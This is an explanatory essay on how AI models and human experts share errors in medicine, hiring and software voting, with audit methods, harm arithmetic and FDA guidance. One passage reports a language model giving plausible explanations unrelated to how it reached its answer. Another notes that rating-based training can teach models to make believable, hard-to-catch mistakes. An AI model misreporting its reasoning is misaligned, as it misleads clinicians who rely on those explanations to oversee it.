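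People sometimes trust machines too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which a program for reading chest X-rays was better than 78% of them at distinguishing normal from abnormal images. Yet seeing the program's results didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average, because they gave those results too little weight. They may have done so partly because the program was not a language model and didn't write persuasive explanations. A general warning to trust AI less would have made these radiologists even more likely to ignore good advice. The program helped most when it gave a confident prediction and the radiologist was unsure, but its uncertain predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

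## What the shape of errors changes in high-stakes use

When a hospital is deciding whether to use a model, comparing the model's error rate with its doctors' leaves out how serious the errors are and how many the staff will catch. The comparison also doesn't show whether every hospital using the model will make the same mistakes, or whether the model fails on the same patients that doctors misdiagnose.

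### One mistake at a thousand hospitals

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each see one patient with the same difficult condition, and each hospital has its own expert who independently has a 1% chance of getting the case wrong. About 10 experts will get it wrong. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so there will usually be between 4 and 16 failures.

Now suppose every hospital uses the same model, which always gives the same answer to this case and has a 1% chance of being wrong. Either no hospital fails or all 1,000 do. The average is still 10 failures (0.01 × 1,000), so a comparison of error rates would show no difference.

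The difference matters if the health system can cope with a few failures but not with many. Suppose a national treatment centre can save up to 50 misdiagnosed patients in time. With independent experts, it will practically always have enough beds. If the shared model fails, it will misdiagnose all 1,000 patients, and the centre will turn away 950. The model has a 1% chance of failing on each condition, so an average of 9.5 patients per condition will go without treatment. Even a model with a tenth of the experts' error rate would leave an average of 0.95 patients untreated, while the experts would leave almost none.

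On the other hand, people can discover and correct a shared mistake more easily. If each of 1,000 hospitals had only a 1% chance of noticing the model's mistake, the chance that at least one would notice it would be above 99.99%. The developer could then correct the model everywhere, whereas correcting one expert does nothing for the other 999. But this only helps if the hospital reports the mistake, and only for patients seen after the correction.

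Real experts and models fall between these extremes. Experts learn from the same textbooks and share some mistakes, and a model may answer differently when two hospitals describe the same patient in different words.

To estimate how much shared errors would matter in hiring, Kim and colleagues simulated several firms that used language models to rank the same applicants for the same job, with each firm interviewing its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all 20 used one model that always gave the same ranking, 75% would get none. In the simulation, when each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none. We can't attribute the whole 20% to the models, because some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, and 20 human recruiters would probably have agreed about many of them.

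Buying models from different companies may do little to prevent shared errors if the companies trained them on the same data. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that when decision-makers' systems shared training data, the same people were more likely to get a bad result from all of them. Results were mixed for systems built on the same model, and depended on how developers adapted the model to each task.

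### Programs that fail together

A second reader can correct a mistake only if it gets that case right itself. Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they tried to make software safer by writing several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million.

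Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million inputs.

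The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect two or more programs to fail together on about 127 inputs, given their individual failure rates. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of them.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both universities, so they probably didn't come from a particular teacher. In one, students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, but forgot one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) that three points on a line can form. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless, and warned that their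 result might not extend to other programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write and test software. Forty-eight of their programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these failed on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 would be expected if failures were unrelated. The most common fault was again geometric. The programs had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

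Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for the method. But more than half of the original average came from one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so voting did much less to prevent failures from faults that many programs shared. Voting did protect against accidentally choosing the worst program, since no group of three failed more than 419 times.

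Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement it would bring if their failures were unrelated. When the same model had written all three, the figure fell below 30%, so using different models helps somewhat.

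Models also fail together on difficult medical cases. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real cases, most of which included X-rays or other images and most of which involved bones and joints. The systems passed 21% of the time, and all seven failed on 11 of the cases. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect about 6 such cases at that pass rate. On average, two systems both passed or both failed on 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% expected by chance, which gives an error consistency of about 0.23.

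Sharma and colleagues conclude that a second opinion from another company's model is rarely an independent check. This seems right for the cases they tested, but they chose each one because it contained something they expected to mislead a model. The models might share fewer errors on ordinary patients. No doctors took the test, so the results can't show whether a doctor would have been a better second reader.

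### An audit of shared errors

Amoei and colleagues propose that before adopting a model, each hospital measure how much the model's errors overlap with those of its own clinicians. Clinicians first record their diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then gives the same information to a fixed version of the model and scores both sets of answers against a reference chosen in advance.

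They illustrate this with invented figures. In 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), or about 7. Both are wrong on 15, 2.1 times as many.

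A hospital could do better by using both its clinicians and the model than by replacing the clinicians, which it might do if it looked only at error rates. The clinician and the model disagree on at least 140 cases, and Amoei and colleagues would send these to a second clinician. If the second clinician settled 80% of the 140 correctly, 28 errors would remain, plus the 15 shared ones. The error rate would be 4.3%, well below that of either the clinicians or the model alone. One case in seven would need an extra review.

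Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could reject a model if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as expected by chance. This ratio can be misleading by itself, and the counts in the table are a better guide. For example, a better model might be wrong only on the 15 cases that the original model and the clinicians both got wrong. The rate of shared errors expected by chance would be 0.095 × 0.015, or 0.14%, so the actual rate would be 10.5 times as high. Yet the better model would correct the same 80 clinician errors as the original and add none of its own. The audit also has a separate accuracy requirement, but a hospital that applied the 1.2 limit strictly would still reject this model.

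The audit also has to be large. If serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, a hospital must review about 1,000 cases to expect 10 examples. Detecting overlap takes many more. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a model whose errors were unrelated to the clinicians' would pass the 1.2 test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

The pass rate is so low because the whole confidence interval must lie below the limit, which in this example is about 8.5 shared errors per 1,000 cases. If an audit of 1,000 cases found only 3 shared errors, the interval would still extend to about 8.8. The audit would pass only if the model and the clinicians shared two errors or fewer, when chance alone would produce about 7. The problem is worse for software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical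 Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can establish that such programs fail independently.

Clinicians have to judge each case before seeing the model's answer, because otherwise their errors would not be independent of the model's. They might follow the model, as physicians did in the automation-bias trials, or the model might repeat what they had written. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to keep judging first after the hospital adopts the model, and to treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement is harder to interpret, since it can mean both are right or both have made the same mistake.

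A hospital would also need to repeat the audit after every important update. An update can make a model more accurate on average but less useful as a second reader, if a larger share of its remaining errors are on cases that clinicians also get wrong. Many hospitals would struggle to keep up, because developers release new versions every few months and experts must review every case in the audit.

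Amoei and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody has published such an audit of unaided clinicians and a fixed model on a hospital's own cases. They cite a study by Zöller and colleagues of 2,133 written cases, in which models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. But they also cite a breast-cancer screening study in which the tumours that radiologists found difficult were difficult for AI too. A hospital therefore has some reason to expect a model to catch mistakes that a second doctor or a second model would miss, but no good estimate of how many.

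### More human-like errors or new checks

Schneier and Sanders suggest two ways to deal with strange errors. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, or institutions could build new checks for the mistakes that models make now. Their essay doesn't discuss what either would cost.

Developers could adapt the training method in which people rate a model's replies and the model learns to produce replies they like, so that a mistake is penalised more heavily if people find it harder to understand. If this worked, existing safeguards would catch more mistakes. A pharmacist who knew that a model, like a tired doctor, was most likely to get children's doses wrong could check those most carefully.

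But a model with human-like errors may also get the same cases wrong as the person checking it. In the audit example, suppose this training left the model with 75 errors but raised the number it shares with clinicians from 15 to 45. The model would then be right on only 50 of the 95 cases the clinicians got wrong, down from 80. That is a serious loss if the hospital uses the model as a second opinion. It matters less if the model writes a first draft and a person with enough time and information checks every line, because predictable errors are easier to look for.

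If people penalize absurd mistakes more than believable ones, a model may learn to make believable mistakes, which are harder to catch. The lawyers in Mata v. Avianca defended invented court decisions that looked real, but they might have noticed absurd ones.

Copying only some features of human errors would be safer. If a model expressed low confidence when it was likely to be wrong, people would know which answers to check, even if it made errors they didn't expect. Training a model to state its confidence accurately aims directly at this, and doesn't require the model to fail on the same cases as people.

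Schneier and Sanders suggest a new kind of check, in which a model is asked the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and the answers are combined. A person would soon tire of this, but a model doesn't. How well it works depends on whether the errors vary between attempts. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on every question, independently at each attempt. A majority of five answers will then be right 84% of the time. If the model instead always gets the same 30% of questions wrong, the majority will still be right only 70% of the time. A hospital would then pay for five answers without gaining accuracy, and unanimous wrong answers might look more trustworthy than a single one.

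Asking other models also costs more and doesn't guarantee a different answer. In a small comparison on advanced science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got 6 of 46 questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be highly confident. Some of these questions may have been faulty, and there were very few shared errors to study.

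Schneier and Sanders also recommend restricting AI systems to decisions that suit their abilities. A hospital could use the audit to do this, allowing the model only for types of case where the model is accurate and shares few errors with clinicians. The hospital's error rate on the remaining cases would stay the same.

### When fewer errors are worth the strangeness

Schneier and Sanders hold that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their weirdness, not their frequency or severity. But patients have good reason to care more about frequency and severity. Amoei and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnostic errors leave about 795,000 people in the United States dead or permanently disabled each year. If a model could prevent most of this harm, it would be a terrible choice for a hospital to reject it because its remaining errors were strange.

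We can calculate how many fewer errors a model must make to be worth using:

total harm = number of errors × share not caught × average severity

Suppose a doctor makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. Colleagues catch 60% of them, and each uncaught error does 1 unit of harm on average, for a total of 100 × 0.4 × 1 = 40 units. Suppose colleagues catch only 20% of a model's errors because they don't know where to look, and each uncaught error does 3 units of harm on average. Each model error then does an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 units of harm, so the model would do as much harm as the doctor after 40/2.4, or about 17, errors in the same number of cases.

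| | Share caught | Severity if not caught | Harm per error | Errors that cause 40 units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 60% | 1 | 0.4 | 100 |
| Model, usual checks | 20% | 3 | 2.4 | 17 |
| Model, better checks | 60% | 3 | 1.2 | 33 |
| Model, obvious errors | 95% | 3 | 0.15 | 267 |

With the usual checks, a model would cause three times as much harm as the doctor even if it made half as many errors (50 × 2.4 = 120 units). If it made 10 errors, it would cause 24 units of harm and be the better choice, however strange its errors were. The lower-error argument is therefore sound when the difference in errors is large enough, and the table shows how large it has to be.

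Better checks would double the number of errors that the hospital could accept from the model. The last row shows that strange errors can even be an advantage. If staff catch 95% of the errors because they are so absurd, the model could make more than twice as many errors as the doctor and do no more harm. This holds only if someone reads the output before it affects the patient, which does not happen when the model orders drugs by itself.

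A hospital using language models to check clinical work would need separate detection rates for different kinds of error. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested whether models could detect faults that researchers had inserted into clinical work. On a measure where zero means no ability to tell faulty work from sound work, the models scored 0.83 to 0.93 for errors in patients' identities, doses, units and medical codes, but only 0.45 to 0.74 for missing steps and misused evidence. Even among the easier kinds, one model failed to flag four of nine prescriptions with ten times the correct dose. These results are for models, and human checkers may miss different errors.

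The break-even calculation also treats each error as separate, so it leaves out the risk that every hospital fails on the same case. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without such a failure. In their model, decision-makers choose among the same candidates, as employers do. If they all switch to one algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even though the algorithm would be more accurate for any one of them acting alone. This applies most directly to hiring and lending. In medicine, one hospital's correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another from making the same one, so a lower error rate is a stronger argument for a shared algorithm there.

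### What official guidance requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software only if it counts as a device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA issued its latest guidance on this exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. According to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm AGG, software for time-critical decisions still counts as a device, and the FDA warns about automation bias.

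The exclusion relies on professionals to notice a bad recommendation when they can see the reasons for it. This should work when the reasons contain the mistake, such as an outdated dose. It works less well if a model gives convincing reasons that had little to do with how it reached its answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it had added two numbers. Professionals may also read the recommendation before forming their own view, so their review may be less independent than the law assumes.

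The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, but as of June 2026 apparently none that used generative AI, which includes language models. The general-purpose language models that doctors already consult therefore appear not to have passed FDA review.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is not guidance and imposes no requirements, as the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. The FDA is considering stricter scrutiny for devices that act more independently or could do more harm when they are wrong. The agency also acknowledges that some users may not recognise a wrong output, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

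Other proposals come closer to addressing the shape of errors. Developers might have to test whether a device explains its uncertainty and recognises an emergency, according to the National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. They might also have to monitor the underlying language model, which another company may update after the device goes on sale. Such an update could change, without anyone noticing, how much the model's errors overlap with clinicians' errors.

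The FDA is also considering a "competency assessment" based on how physicians train and qualify. Mitchell's warning against judging a model's skill from a few tests applies here, because such an assessment could miss failures on cases that look easy. The proposal also includes a clinical confirmation stage, which might reveal some of these failures if it covered enough unusual patients. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

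Amoei and colleagues examined the World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on models that handle both text and images, and FDA draft guidance from January 2025. They found that guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies where it should take place or how to tell whether it works. Neither document includes a method for measuring which cases a hospital's clinicians and a model both get wrong, and the researchers knew of no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires developers to publish this information.
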